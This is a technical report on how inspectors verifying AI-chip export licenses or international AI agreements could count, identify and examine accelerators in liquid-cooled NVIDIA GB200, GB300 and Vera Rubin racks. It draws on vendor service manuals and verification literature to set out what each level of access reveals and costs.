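# Inspecting dense liquid-cooled AI racks: what an inspector can see and reach

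## What an inspector looks for and how a liquid-cooled AI rack is built

An AI accelerator is a chip package designed for the heavy arithmetic of machine learning, with fast memory mounted beside the processor. Well-known examples are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). For years, most operators (the companies or governments that own or run data centers) bought NVIDIA's accelerators in air-cooled servers that held eight each. Newer designs put dozens of accelerators in one cabinet, called a rack. Pumped liquid removes the heat, and copper cables at the back connect the chips so they work almost like a single computer.

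An inspector here is someone who visits on behalf of a government, treaty body or other outside party to check the hardware against the operator's declaration. In a dense rack, the accelerators are inside closed trays, under metal plates with liquid running through them, so seeing one requires downtime and disassembly.

### Who would inspect, and for what

Export controls are the closest case. The United States restricts which countries and buyers may receive advanced AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, enforces the rules. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an on-site visit in which inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the numbers on file at BIS. The agency could send its own staff or rely on accredited private auditors, though no accreditation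 scheme exists yet. Such an inspector has the fairly narrow task of checking whether the chips are still where the export license allows them to be.

Treaty inspectors would want more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse limits they cannot check, because a state that limits its own AI while a rival secretly carries on puts itself at a strategic disadvantage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, sketch how the checking could work. States would declare the data centers that hold AI chips. Inspectors would visit, count the chips, confirm that a random sample is present and set up cameras so that no chips leave unseen. Scher and Thiergart have in mind a state that might spend billions of dollars on cheating covertly and would be far better equipped than a smuggler.

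Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives one reason not to rely on remote checks: a chip's owner could decline to install the firmware those checks require.

No such agreement is in force. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* on a new dialogue between the two governments about the risks and benefits of AI, which falls far short of admitting each other's inspectors. Two months later, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

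Operators also have their own reasons to inspect hardware. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an organization examines critical hardware for tampering before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. The operator will presumably hand over a tray for these checks without argument, since it is the possible victim of any tampering. In a treaty inspection, however, the operator is the suspect. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies collude against the inspectors. This matters in practice because an inspector will usually need the operator's technicians to open the machine.

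### Four questions that need different access

Checking whether the hardware is as declared means answering four questions. An inspector can answer some of them from the aisle and others only in a laboratory.

An inspector checks whether the declared number of accelerators is present. This requires a declaration to count against, and the available records are weak. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's export filings record cumulative shipments, not what is in a given building today. A rough expected count still helps. If a buyer took delivery of more chips than the building could hold, the inspector can tell without reading serial numbers that some of them are not there.

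An inspector checks the **identity** of the parts, meaning whether they are the ones declared. A box of the right size with the right sticker may hold an older chip or no working hardware. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that men linked to the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replicas for an inspection, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers.

An inspector checks for **additions**, meaning undeclared equipment such as an extra network card or a fiber leading out of the room. This matters most under agreements that allow some uses of a chip and forbid others. Scher and Thiergart favor a rule that limits how fast data can leave a small group of chips. For example, 128 accelerators could have fast links among themselves but an outside connection just wide enough for the text that a finished model produces. Training one model across many such groups requires far more traffic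 than that connection can carry. One hidden link would defeat the limit, even if every accelerator in the room were present and genuine.

**Alteration.** Someone may have changed a chip internally, so that its circuits differ from the published design while its markings look right. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a state laboratory can edit a finished chip's circuits with a focused ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible. Ansari worries more about a backdoor introduced during design, manufacture or packaging, which would affect a whole production run. Any chip an inspector took from that run would contain the evidence, whereas a sample could miss a handful of individually edited chips among thousands of clean ones.

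### Why the chips sit so close together, and why they need liquid

Designers pack dozens of accelerators into one rack so that short copper cables can connect them and they can work as one machine. Accelerators that share the work of one model exchange data constantly, and at the speeds involved an electrical signal fades within a meter or two of plain copper cable. Optical fiber reaches much further, but it needs a transceiver at each end to convert between electricity and light, and across thousands of links the transceivers are expensive and use a lot of power.

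All the heat then comes out of one rack too. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for the DGX GB200, a rack with 72 accelerators, the whole draws about 120 kilowatts, and practically all of that turns into heat. The flow needed to carry it off follows from a short formula:

heat removed per second = density × specific heat × volume per second × temperature rise

Removing 120 kilowatts of heat takes about 10 cubic meters of air every second if the air warms by 10 °C, and all of it has to pass through a cabinet not much larger than a wardrobe. For the same temperature rise, water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as an equal volume of air, so a little under 3 liters a second would be enough.

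### Following the coolant, the power and the data

The liquid's circuit starts at the coolant distribution unit, a cabinet containing pumps and a heat exchanger. One unit may serve a single rack or a row. The building's water runs through one side of the exchanger, and a separate, cleaner loop runs through the other side and on to the racks. Heat crosses through thin metal walls, and the liquids never mix.

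From there the pumps push cool liquid into the supply manifold, a vertical pipe at the back of the rack with an outlet at the height of each tray. A tray is a flat metal enclosure that slides in from the front like a drawer. Compute trays hold the accelerators and their host processors, and switch trays hold the chips that pass data between accelerators. In many of these designs, the tray connects to the manifold through a blind-mate connector, a coupling that engages automatically as the tray slides into place, out of the technician's sight. Spring-loaded valves shut both halves of the connector when they separate, so a technician can remove the tray without draining the loop.

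Inside the tray, tubes carry the liquid to the cold plates. A cold plate is a metal block, usually copper, with fine channels cut through it. It presses against the chip through a thin layer of heat-conducting material. The liquid picks up heat there, leaves through a second connector, and flows down the return manifold to the distribution unit. In a compute tray of the DGX GB200, only the accelerators and host processors have cold plates, while fans cool the network cards and storage drives. The plates therefore cover the parts that matter most to an inspector.

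Shelves of power supplies in the rack convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to the bus bar, a metal conductor that runs up the back of the rack. At that voltage, 120 kilowatts requires about 2,400 amperes, which is why the conductor is a solid bar. NVIDIA fits eight shelves of 33 kilowatts each, so the rack can keep running if half of them fail.

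Data travels over separate networks. The fastest, which NVIDIA calls NVLink, joins the accelerators to the switch trays through cartridges of copper cable at the back and stays inside the rack. Ordinary network cards connect the trays to other racks and to storage. A slower management network connects to the management controller, a small separate computer in each tray that reports inventory, temperatures and faults even when the main processors are off. A person in front of the rack sees a stack of tray fronts. The manifolds, the bus bar and the cable cartridges are accessible from the rear, but the points where they meet a tray are hidden while the tray is in place.

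### Five levels of access

A scale from 0 to 4 describes how far an inspector goes into this structure. The table shows what each level can settle in principle, given a cooperative operator and enough time. An in-place check is one that stops at level 0 or 1.

| Level of access | Count | Identity | Addition | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: rack closed and running | Trays by eye; accelerators only from electronic reports | Signed replies from running chips; outer labels | Cables and boxes outside the trays | Nothing by eye |
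| 1: tray pulled out | As at level 0, with the tray's weight as a rough check | Labels on the tray body | Rear connectors, and anything between tray and cable cartridge | Nothing by eye |
| 2: tray cover off | Cold plates in the accelerator positions | Labels on boards and cards | Cards, cables and most of the board's upper face | Nothing by eye |
| 3: cold plate off | The accelerator packages themselves | Markings on the package | The area under the plates | Outward traces of rework |
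| 4: destructive examination | No further gain | The chips inside the package | Parts hidden inside the package | Circuits of the one part examined |

The inspector gets a better view for checking count and addition at each step down to level 3, but identity doesn't follow this pattern. Its strongest evidence at the first four levels is probably attestation, a statement that a chip signs with a key stored inside it to prove which chip it is and what firmware it runs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers only as a screen, because people can forge them, and confirming identity by attestation from a powered-on chip. Pulling out the tray lets the inspector see it but cuts the power, so its chips can no longer sign new statements. The inspector then needs another way to link the earlier signature to the hardware in the tray.

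Inspectors cannot check for alteration below level 4, and may not be able to at level 4 either. A laboratory can grind a chip down layer by layer and photograph the wiring, but someone must then decide whether billions of transistors match the design files. Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an open research problem. Cankaya goes further and treats any processor made outside the relying party's own country as untrusted "even if inspected". The verification system in Cankaya's draft therefore omits deep inspection of silicon. Inspectors check a sample of devices to see who made them and whether the seals are intact, while guards and sensors continuously monitor who touches the equipment and how the verification devices are wired. If that approach is right, level 4 matters less than the scale suggests, and verification depends more on the addition question.

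### The claim that inspection needs no new technology

Ansari's paper sorts 20 ways of governing AI hardware by readiness. It puts physical inspection in the top tier, "currently deployable", meaning that working prototypes or production systems exist. Ansari supports this rating by citing a finding that there are no technological hurdles. If that holds for liquid-cooled racks, the remaining problems are political will and staff.

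The finding comes from *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a short workshop paper that grades a long list of interventions. Its entry on inspections reads, in full, "Conduct periodic physical audits of datacenters to verify chip inventories." The entry is graded High, meaning no technological hurdles, though Barnett and colleagues call their grades preliminary best estimates. They graded an inventory check, which covers the count question and perhaps part of the identity question. They do not discuss trays, cold plates, how anyone would reach an accelerator, or added or altered parts.

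Ansari's entry on inspection also leaves out rack construction. It lists labor as the limit, since inspections take many people and cannot run continuously. The entry also contains evidence for a lower rating. One source it cites places short-notice inspections and destructive testing of hardware samples in its highest level of assurance, which it describes as not yet feasible. Another describes physical inspection as needing some more research but no fundamental breakthrough. Ansari's stated rule is to adopt the more conservative assessment where sources disagree. Under that rule, "near-term", the tier for mechanisms that still need engineering work, looks like the better fit. Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are one author's reading of the literature, made without a formal survey of experts.

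Scher and Thiergart had reached a similar conclusion in 2024, calling inspection with a chip registry technically feasible today but politically difficult. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Aaron Scher co-wrote both papers. The 2024 paper also concerns the same task, counting declared chips.

The verdict is probably right for counting, at least to the nearest tray. It is harder to apply to proposals that depend on removing individual accelerators. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS ask operators at short notice to ship back particular chips, and they expect little disruption because data centers already replace failed ones. Their evidence is a study of 1,056 NVIDIA A100 and H100 accelerators, the two generations before the GB200, which found that about 0.45% a year needed replacing. In the GB200 rack, the accelerators share compute boards with the host processors,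 under cold plates, so the smallest unit an operator could ship is probably a board with several accelerators or the whole tray.

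## NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 NVL72: what can be seen and what removing a tray involves

The DGX GB200 is NVIDIA's own version of a rack design called the GB200 NVL72. The design's successor, the GB300 NVL72, has newer accelerators in a rack of the same layout. Server makers sell their own versions, and Lenovo has put the service manual for its GB300 rack online. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* covers all the parts a technician can replace, from storage drives to the manifold, but has no procedure for an accelerator, a cold plate or the loop of coolant pipes inside a tray. The smallest part on the list that contains an accelerator is the compute tray, which holds four, so an operator would have to ship the whole tray if an agency asked for a particular chip.

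### The front of the rack

The rack is about 2.2 meters tall and 60 centimeters wide. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a set of conference slides by an NVIDIA engineer, shows ten compute trays, then nine switch trays, then eight more compute trays. Both kinds of tray have the same height and width, so an inspector has to tell them apart before counting accelerators. Mistaking all 27 for compute trays would give a count of 108 accelerators instead of 72.

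Lenovo's *Compute tray front view* identifies everything on the face of a compute tray. The tray has eight bays for storage drives, power and reset buttons, a blue light that helps a technician find the tray, and sockets for a screen and USB devices. Two network cards have two sockets each, running at up to 800 gigabits per second. A third network card, a BlueField-3 with its own processor, has two sockets running at up to 400 gigabits per second. Three slower network sockets are for management.

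This is probably the most useful view of the rack for spotting additions. Each compute tray has six fast network sockets, so the rack has 108, and an inspector can trace the cable from every one while the machines run. The inspector needs the drawing for the exact model, because the number of sockets varies. NVIDIA describes a DGX GB200 tray as having four single-port network cards and two dual-port BlueField-3 cards, which makes eight fast sockets, all legitimate.

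The switch trays are also worth checking for high-speed cables to another rack's switch trays, which let the accelerators work together in a larger group than an NVL72 declaration implies. In the GB300 rack, the switch trays have no high-speed sockets at the front because the NVLink network does not extend beyond the rack, according to the Lenovo Press product guide *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI*. NVIDIA also designed a GB200 variant that uses extra cables to join the switches of two half-size racks.

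None of the 72 accelerators is visible at level 0. Drives and network cards fill the front of each tray, and the accelerators sit under cold plates beneath a metal cover. The tray's green light shows that it is running, but not what is inside. An inspector at this level counts the trays and multiplies by four to get the number of accelerators, assuming that each tray contains what its model number implies.

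Lenovo's *Identify the compute tray and access the BMC* describes one label with the tray's machine type and serial number, and two more with network addresses, for the main system and the management controller. To check a list of accelerator serial numbers against these labels, an inspector would need a separate record of which chips went into which tray.

Some accelerators may not be in a rack. Lenovo Press recommends that customers keep spare trays on site, at least 2% of the number in use. A site with 1,000 racks has 18,000 compute trays, so it would keep at least 360 spares with four accelerators each, or 1,440 accelerators. A declaration has to cover these spares as well.

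### The back of the rack

An inspector sees the two manifolds, four cable cartridges and the bus bar behind the trays. Each cartridge is a closed case that hides its wiring.

An inspector who suspected an undeclared device behind these parts would have to shut down all 72 accelerators to look for it. Lenovo's instructions for reaching the bus bar require the technician to disconnect all power, remove every tray and power shelf, and loosen 54 screws on the bracket that supports the cable cartridges. It would be an awkward hiding place, though, because the cartridges carry only traffic within the rack, and any cable leading from them to another rack would probably be visible from the rear aisle.

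According to NVIDIA's (2025) guide to partitioning GB200 racks, the rack's serial number comes from a memory chip on the cable cartridge. If a technician moved the cartridge to another frame, the number would presumably move with it, so an inspector who uses the number to track racks should also mark the frame.

### Taking a compute tray out

Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* describes the work for a technician who is returning a faulty tray to the company. In order, the technician has to:

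1. Power off the tray and disconnect its cables.
2. Open the handles on both sides and slide the tray out until it stops. The coolant, power and NVLink connectors at the back come apart as it moves.
3. Press the white latches on the rails, take the tray out of the rack completely and place it on a lift tool. It weighs 29 kilograms.
4. Cover the four NVLink connectors, cap the two coolant connectors and take the inner rails off the tray.
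5. Drain the coolant. A hose with a valve goes on the left coolant connector and releases any pressure into a five-liter container. An air compressor on the right connector then blows air through at 25 psi (about 1.7 bar) for around five minutes, until the liquid stops flowing.
6. Flush the tray with nitrogen for at least five seconds, close the outlet and bring the pressure up to 25 psi.
7. Attach a tag with the date and time, the technician's name, the pressure reading and the type of coolant.
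8. Seal the tray in a plastic bag, apply a Lenovo tamper label, pack it in a carton and strap the carton to a pallet, which takes at most four.

The nitrogen presumably protects the emptied pipes from corrosion. It also lets the recipient check for leaks, since the pressure on arrival should be close to the figure on the tag.

The tag and the tamper label give an inspector only limited evidence. The technician who fills in the tag may work for the operator being inspected. The label goes on after all the other work, so at best it shows that nobody opened the bag between packing and delivery. To know that the tray in the laboratory is the one removed from the rack, an inspector has to watch the whole sequence or put a seal on the tray before it leaves the slot.

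Lenovo also requires the technician to remove the storage drives before returning a tray. That could make a treaty inspection easier to accept, because an operator's data and model files would stay in the building. The M.2 drive that starts the operating system is under the cover, so anyone following these rules has to open the tray before shipping it, and an inspector who is present can look inside with little extra effort.

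### Opening the tray without draining it

A technician can take the cover off while the coolant is still in the tray. The instructions for the M.2 drive settle this. Lenovo's *Remove an M.2 drive from a compute tray* starts with the tray powered off and its cables disconnected. It then lets the technician slide the tray out on its rails or remove it from the rack entirely. The technician loosens four screws, presses a latch on each side, slides the cover slightly toward the rear and lifts it off. None of the steps involves coolant. (The product guide advertises "toolless" cover removal, but the four screws in the service manual are the better guide.)

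So looking under the cover requires only a powered-down tray, a screwdriver and enough room in the aisle to pull out a tray 77 centimeters deep. The compressor, nitrogen cylinder, tag and packaging are for shipping the tray. The lift tool and connector caps are needed when the tray is removed completely from the rack. An inspector might ask for complete removal to examine the rear connectors, which are probably still inside the rack when the tray is resting on its rails.

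With the cover off, the inspector sees the cold plates that hide the accelerators, plus the hoses, boards, fans and cards around them. Air cools the network cards in the DGX GB200 tray, but in Lenovo's GB300 tray the main network chips also have cold plates. A substituted network chip would therefore be harder to see in the GB300 tray.

A drained tray takes longer to put back. Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack* begins with an optional check of the nitrogen pressure against the tag, after which the technician releases the gas. A pump pushes fresh coolant through the tray until no bubbles appear in the container. The technician opens and closes a valve three to five times to drive out trapped air, holding it shut for about two seconds each time to build a little pressure. The technician then reattaches the rails, removes the covers and caps, and slides the tray into the rack until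 its handles lock.

Lenovo's filling steps assume that the tray arrives empty. For a tray that kept its coolant, the technician should need to do only the last part, which is to check the connectors and push the tray back into place. If any connector is damaged, missing or contains debris, Lenovo tells the technician to replace the tray rather than use it. A careless inspection that bent a contact or left a speck of dirt in a connector could therefore put four accelerators out of service, and an inspection agreement would need to specify who pays.

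### When the rack's own coolant comes out

The connectors seal themselves when a tray comes out, so the rest of the coolant loop stays full and the five-liter container only has to hold that tray's coolant.

A technician drains the rack's manifolds only to replace one. Under Lenovo's *Remove a manifold from the rack*, the technician must first disconnect all power and remove all trays, management switches, power shelves and cable cartridges. The technician then closes the valves on the manifold's hoses, detaches the hoses from the building's supply, puts them in a 30-liter container and blows air through for about ten minutes. Dozens of screws hold the manifold and the brackets around it.

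An inspector has little reason to ask for a manifold to be removed, because it is a steel pipe with connectors and its outer surface is already visible from behind the rack. Removal might matter to someone checking for sensors or devices hidden in the rack's structure, but by the time a manifold comes out, the rack is an empty frame.

### Lifting the cold plates

The GB300 manual stops at the tray, so the closest public guide to level 3 covers another Lenovo product, a liquid-cooled tray built around NVIDIA's GB200 NVL4 board. This board has the same generation of accelerators as the GB200 NVL72, but they connect through a bridge inside the tray instead of the cable cartridges of an NVL72 rack. The boards and cold plates also have different shapes, so the screw counts below don't apply to NVL72 trays. The general sequence probably does, because the GB300 parts list also lists a tray's cold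 plates and internal pipes as one assembly.

In Lenovo's *Remove the water loop*, the technician takes the tray out of its enclosure and removes the cover, a cross bar, the rear wall, the network cards and the drive cages. The technician then removes cable ties and two metal plates that sit on top of the cold plates. Because the pipes are easy to damage if lifted unsupported, the technician attaches a large bracket to the front of the tray to carry the loop, and puts handles on the cold plates. After removing or loosening more than 80 screws, some in a set order, the technician flips the cold plates over onto the bracket and lifts out the whole loop. The procedure does not include a step for draining the loop.

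An inspector can see the accelerator packages only at this stage, and they still have old heat-conducting material on them. After the technician wipes it off with alcohol pads, any markings on the packages should be readable.

Reassembly is the delicate part. Lenovo's *Install the water loop* calls for four heat-conducting materials in different places. The technician uses a stencil to position phase-change material, which softens when warm and fills small gaps, and a plastic jig to position soft putty pads. Gap pads go on the part of the loop that covers the host board, and a 0.2-milliliter line of a specified grease goes on the cold plate. The technician then tightens the cold-plate screws in sequence with a torque screwdriver, first lightly and then to about five times that torque.

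The precision matters because each GB300 accelerator can draw 1,400 watts. If a pad is missing or a plate is slightly tilted, part of the chip can overheat, and nobody may notice until the tray is under load again. An operator could reasonably refuse to let an inspector's staff do this work. The operator could also blame an inspection for any later failure, which would be hard for the inspector to disprove.

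A technician can also expose one board's accelerators without lifting out the whole assembly. In Lenovo's *Remove the GB200-NVL4 board*, the technician frees the cold plate over one of the tray's two boards, flips it and screws it to the cross bar while it is still part of the loop. The page describes how to replace a board, so an inspector who only wanted to look might be able to skip some steps, but would still need to replace the old thermal material.

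### How an air-cooled server compares

Accelerators in air-cooled servers are hidden too, because a heat sink (a block of metal fins) covers each chip much as a cold plate does. Under Dell's instructions for an eight-GPU server, the technician removes the system cover, pulls out a fan cage, releases ten screws, slides the GPU tray out of the back and takes off its top cover. The inspector then sees heat sinks and has reached roughly the equivalent of level 2.

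Looking inside an air-cooled server can also be heavier work than opening a liquid-cooled NVL72 tray. For a Lenovo air-cooled server with eight B300 accelerators, Lenovo's *Remove the GPU shuttle* requires two people and a lift that can support 181 kilograms. A GB300 compute tray weighs 29 kilograms and can stay on its rails while the technician opens it.

The air-cooled design makes the next step, removing a single accelerator, easier. In Lenovo's procedure for that server, the technician removes each accelerator and its heat sink together as a module. An operator could in principle pull one module, show it to an inspector or ship it, and leave the other seven accelerators in place. The server has no coolant to contain and no loop connecting the eight chips. If the heat sink comes off, the technician still has to clean and replace the thermal material.

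In the GB300 tray, as in the GB200's, accelerators and host processors share boards. Lenovo Press notes that NVIDIA solders the processor to its board, so replacing a processor means replacing the entire module. Requesting one accelerator from such a rack means requesting a whole tray, with four accelerators and two processors. Under Avellar and Grunewald's ship-back proposal, each requested chip would bring three other accelerators with it if the chosen chips are in different trays. The inspectors would get a larger sample, but the operator would lose four times as much capacity as the requested chips alone provide.

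### What happens to the other 68 accelerators

Removing one compute tray takes four accelerators out of the rack. The other 68 still have power and coolant, because each tray has its own connection to the bus bar and the manifolds. Whether they keep doing useful work depends on how the operator was using the rack.

NVIDIA built the NVL72 so that a program can treat the memory of all 72 accelerators as a shared pool. NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* (2025) describes the service that sets this up by mapping the memory of accelerators in one tray so that accelerators in other trays can read and write it. If an operator has spread a single large model across the whole rack, removing a tray takes away part of the model, and the job will probably stop until the operator restarts it on fewer accelerators or the tray comes back. If separate jobs run on separate trays, only the jobs using the missing tray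 need to stop.

The operator can arrange the second situation in advance. NVIDIA's partition guide explains how to divide a rack into groups of accelerators with isolated data paths. A group can be any set of nodes (a node is usually one tray) or as small as one accelerator. The guide also describes partitions for equipment marked "out for repair" and a maintenance procedure for compute trays. With some notice, an operator could therefore finish or save the affected work and isolate the tray before an inspector touches it.

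Some inspectors would rather not give notice. As a compromise, an inspector could choose the tray with the operator present, keep it in sight and allow a short delay while the software moves the work elsewhere. Nobody can swap a 29-kilogram tray unseen while someone is standing in front of it, but the inspector would still have to judge how long a delay is safe.

Here too, a spare tray already filled with coolant would let the site replace the four missing accelerators sooner, because the technician could install it while the inspector examines the original. The inspector would then have to record that the slot holds different hardware.

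Removing a switch tray affects the rack differently from removing a compute tray. Each of the nine switch trays contains two switch chips with 72 ports each, for a total of 1,296 ports, or 18 per accelerator. This is consistent with a design in which every accelerator has one link to every switch chip. Removing one switch tray would then take away two of the 18 links from each of the 72 accelerators. Even if the rack can run with reduced bandwidth, the operator could not confine the effect to a few accelerators. The physical work is similar, since Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* uses much the same draining and nitrogen equipment as the compute tray procedure. An inspector who samples both kinds of tray should expect the operator to object more to removing switch trays.

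After any of this work, the operator will want to test the hardware. NVIDIA recommends a stress test after servicing a DGX GB200, and the standard version takes about 20 minutes. These manuals give few other durations. They include the time for blowing out coolant but not for removing a tray, opening it or lifting a cold plate, so an inspectorate would have to time those steps itself. The operator would also lose computing time.

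### Who may do the work

The manufacturers reserve nearly all of these tasks for trained people. The May 2025 service manual for the DGX GB200 (NVIDIA, 2025) lists three parts that a customer can replace: a power supply, the module that manages a power shelf, and a front storage drive. None of them contains an accelerator. The customer has to contact NVIDIA's support service for instructions on any other part.

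Lenovo's *Parts list* divides the work in almost the same way. It allows customers to replace power supplies, their management module and the front drives, but reserves compute trays, switch trays, cable cartridges, manifolds and the internal M.2 drive for trained technicians. Under that rule, even level 1 is a technician's job, although sliding out a tray takes no tools.

Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* says that a Lenovo-certified technician should perform service work, but it allows people without the certificate to do so if they have full access to the technical information, accept responsibility for the operation and understand its risks. The tool lists also mention "self-maintainers", customers who service their own racks. The wording is stricter for switch trays, where Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray replacement (trained technician only)* requires certification by Lenovo's service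 organization.

A treaty or an export license could presumably override these service terms, but it would be harder to do without skilled technicians. If the operator's technicians handle the tray, the inspector depends on people who work for the party under suspicion. The manufacturer's technicians would be more independent of the operator, but if a government is inspecting American hardware in a rival country, the host might object to them. An inspectorate could also train its own staff on a spare tray. Level 2 seems to need only modest training, since the work involves rails, latches and four screws. Level 3 would take regular practice and the right jigs for each model.

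NVIDIA says to extend only one piece of equipment from a rack at a time, and Lenovo warns that leaving several trays open at once could tip the rack. Whoever does the work would therefore have to open a rack's 18 compute trays one at a time. With enough technicians, inspectors could open one tray in each of 18 racks at the same time.

The table shows what each level requires. The rows for levels 0 to 2 describe the NVL72 racks, and the row for level 3 is based on the GB200 NVL4 tray. NVIDIA's stress test would add 20 minutes to each of the times shown for levels 1 to 3.

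| Level | What the inspector can see | Tools | People | Documented time | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: rack closed and running | Tray fronts, network sockets and cables; manifolds, cartridge cases and bus bar from behind | None | Inspector alone | None needed | None to the hardware |
| 1: tray slid out on its rails | Outside of the tray body | None | Trained technician | None given | Tipping; damage to rear connectors |
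| 1: tray lifted out | Rear connectors as well | Lift tool, connector covers and caps | Trained technician; number not stated | None given | Dropped tray; dirt in connectors; small spills |
| 1: tray packed for shipping | Nothing more, except that removing the M.2 drive opens the cover | Compressor, drain hoses, nitrogen, packaging | Trained technician; number not stated | About 5 minutes to blow out coolant | Spills; leaks or trapped air after refilling |
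| 2: cover off | Cold plates, hoses, boards and cards | Screwdriver | Trained technician | None given | Static electricity; contact with hoses or cables |
| 3: cold plates off | Accelerator packages and their markings | Torque screwdriver, lifting bracket, handles, stencil and jig; new pads and grease | Trained technician; number not stated | None given | Damaged pipes and leaks; overheating after poor reassembly |

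## NVIDIA Vera Rubin: what cable-free trays change for an inspector

The GB300's successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, keeps the same rack layout but has a very different compute tray. NVIDIA lists the rack as available now, with 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 Vera host processors. The trays have no fans and almost no internal cables, and their parts plug together as modules, so a technician can probably take one apart faster than a GB300 tray. But an inspector who only lifts the cover will see less, because cold plates now cover nearly everything inside.

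From the aisle, the rack looks much the same as before, with 18 compute trays of four accelerators each and nine switch trays. Counting accelerators takes more care, because NVIDIA now sells four other kinds of rack to install beside it. One holds host processors without accelerators, and another holds Groq 3 LPX chips, a separate line of accelerators for running trained models. An inspector has to know each rack's type before multiplying trays by four. A declaration that lists only Rubin accelerators would leave out the Groq racks.

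The declaration also has to define an accelerator. Until late December 2025, NVIDIA called this rack the NVL144 because it counted the two large pieces of silicon in each Rubin package separately. A declaration based on older documents could list 144 accelerators for a rack that has 72 packages.

### Inside the tray

Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, a hardware analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the tray into six kinds of module.

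| Module | Number | Position | Main contents | Can a customer substitute its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor board ("Strata") | 2 | Rear | Two accelerators, one host processor and its memory | No |
| Midplane | 1 | Upright across the middle | Connectors and wiring between front and rear | No |
| Network module ("Orchid") | 4 | Front left and front right, in stacked pairs | Two network chips, two 800-gigabit sockets, one storage drive slot | No |
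| BlueField-4 | 1 | Front center | A processor with its own memory, drive, network chip and management controller | Yes |
| Power delivery | 1 | Above the BlueField-4 | Converters from 50 to 12 volts | Yes |
| System management | 1 | Right of the BlueField-4 | Management and security controllers | Yes |

The midplane is a circuit board that replaces most of the cables. The processor boards plug into it from behind and the other modules from the front. NVIDIA had to move the network chips to make this work. In a GB300 tray, they are near the accelerators, and cables carry their signals to the sockets at the front because signals that fast would fade too much in a circuit board. In the new tray, the network chips are beside their sockets, and only a slower signal has to cross roughly 50 centimeters of board.

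Coolant enters at the left rear and flows to a small manifold in the middle of the tray. From there it passes through a separate cold plate on each module and leaves at the right rear. Each module connects to the manifold through miniature couplings that engage as the module slides in.

"Cable-free" is a slight exaggeration. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, a report from a press tour, describes an open compute tray with two cables, at least one of them for power. Each switch tray also has a cabled connection between its main board and its management module.

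The front of the tray is still the most important place to look for additions at level 0, and it has more sockets than before. Each tray has four network modules with two sockets each, for a total of eight per tray and 144 per rack, not counting those on the BlueField-4. Chu and colleagues also describe a version with four faster sockets per tray, which would give 72 per rack. In both versions, each accelerator has 1.6 terabits per second of bandwidth to the network outside the rack, double that of the GB300. If an agreement capped outside traffic, as Scher and Thiergart propose, the inspector would have to confirm that most of this capacity was disconnected.

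### What the five-minute figure covers

At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the redesign cuts the time to assemble a compute tray from two hours to five minutes. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* puts the old time at about 100 minutes and the improvement at 18-fold, which implies a new time of between five and six minutes, close to Huang's figure.

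The figure covers factory assembly, where workers or machines put finished modules into an empty enclosure to make a complete tray. Chu and colleagues say Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron can automate this step. Smaller manufacturers can do it by hand, though less efficiently.

Some of the time saving probably comes from moving work to an earlier stage. Workers fit the GB300's cold plates during tray assembly, whereas the board factory attaches Vera Rubin's straight after soldering the components, so the five minutes don't include that work.

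An inspection starts with a finished tray in a working rack. The midplane doesn't make it any quicker to power off the tray and slide it out, and the tray must still be drained before shipping.

NVIDIA also claims that servicing is faster. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports the company's figure as 18 times faster "assembly and service". It is unlikely that both jobs sped up by exactly the same factor, and the claim includes no separate time for any repair. The safest reading is that NVIDIA measured assembly and expects servicing to improve as well. The claim is not a good enough reason for an inspectorate to plan on opening a tray in five minutes.

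Two other NVIDIA figures concern installation time. The company told Tom's Hardware that a rack is powered on 47 minutes after the truck arrives. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Center Offers A Stunning 40,000,000x Compute Growth* reports a drop from two days to two hours and credits the new mounting system. Faster installation shortens the time an inspector's count stays valid, though it doesn't help the inspector examine anything. If an operator can have a new rack running within an hour or two of delivery, a morning count may be wrong by evening unless someone watches the loading dock.

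### Removing half a tray

The redesign helps an inspector most once the tray is out and the cover is off. On the press tour, NVIDIA demonstrated a retention arm, a lever that holds a processor board in place. Tom's Hardware reports that the boards slide in and out in seconds. Each board comes with its own cold plate, so technicians wouldn't need to lift out one large assembly of plates and pipes, as they would with the GB200 NVL4 tray.

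This could let an operator hand over a single processor board instead of a whole tray. Under Avellar and Grunewald's ship-back idea, the operator would then ship one other accelerator with each requested chip, instead of three.

An operator may also be more willing to hand over the processor board, because the storage drives in this design are on the network modules and the BlueField-4 and could stay in the building. The board's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. The board would still contain small chips that store firmware, and a cautious operator might object to handing those over.

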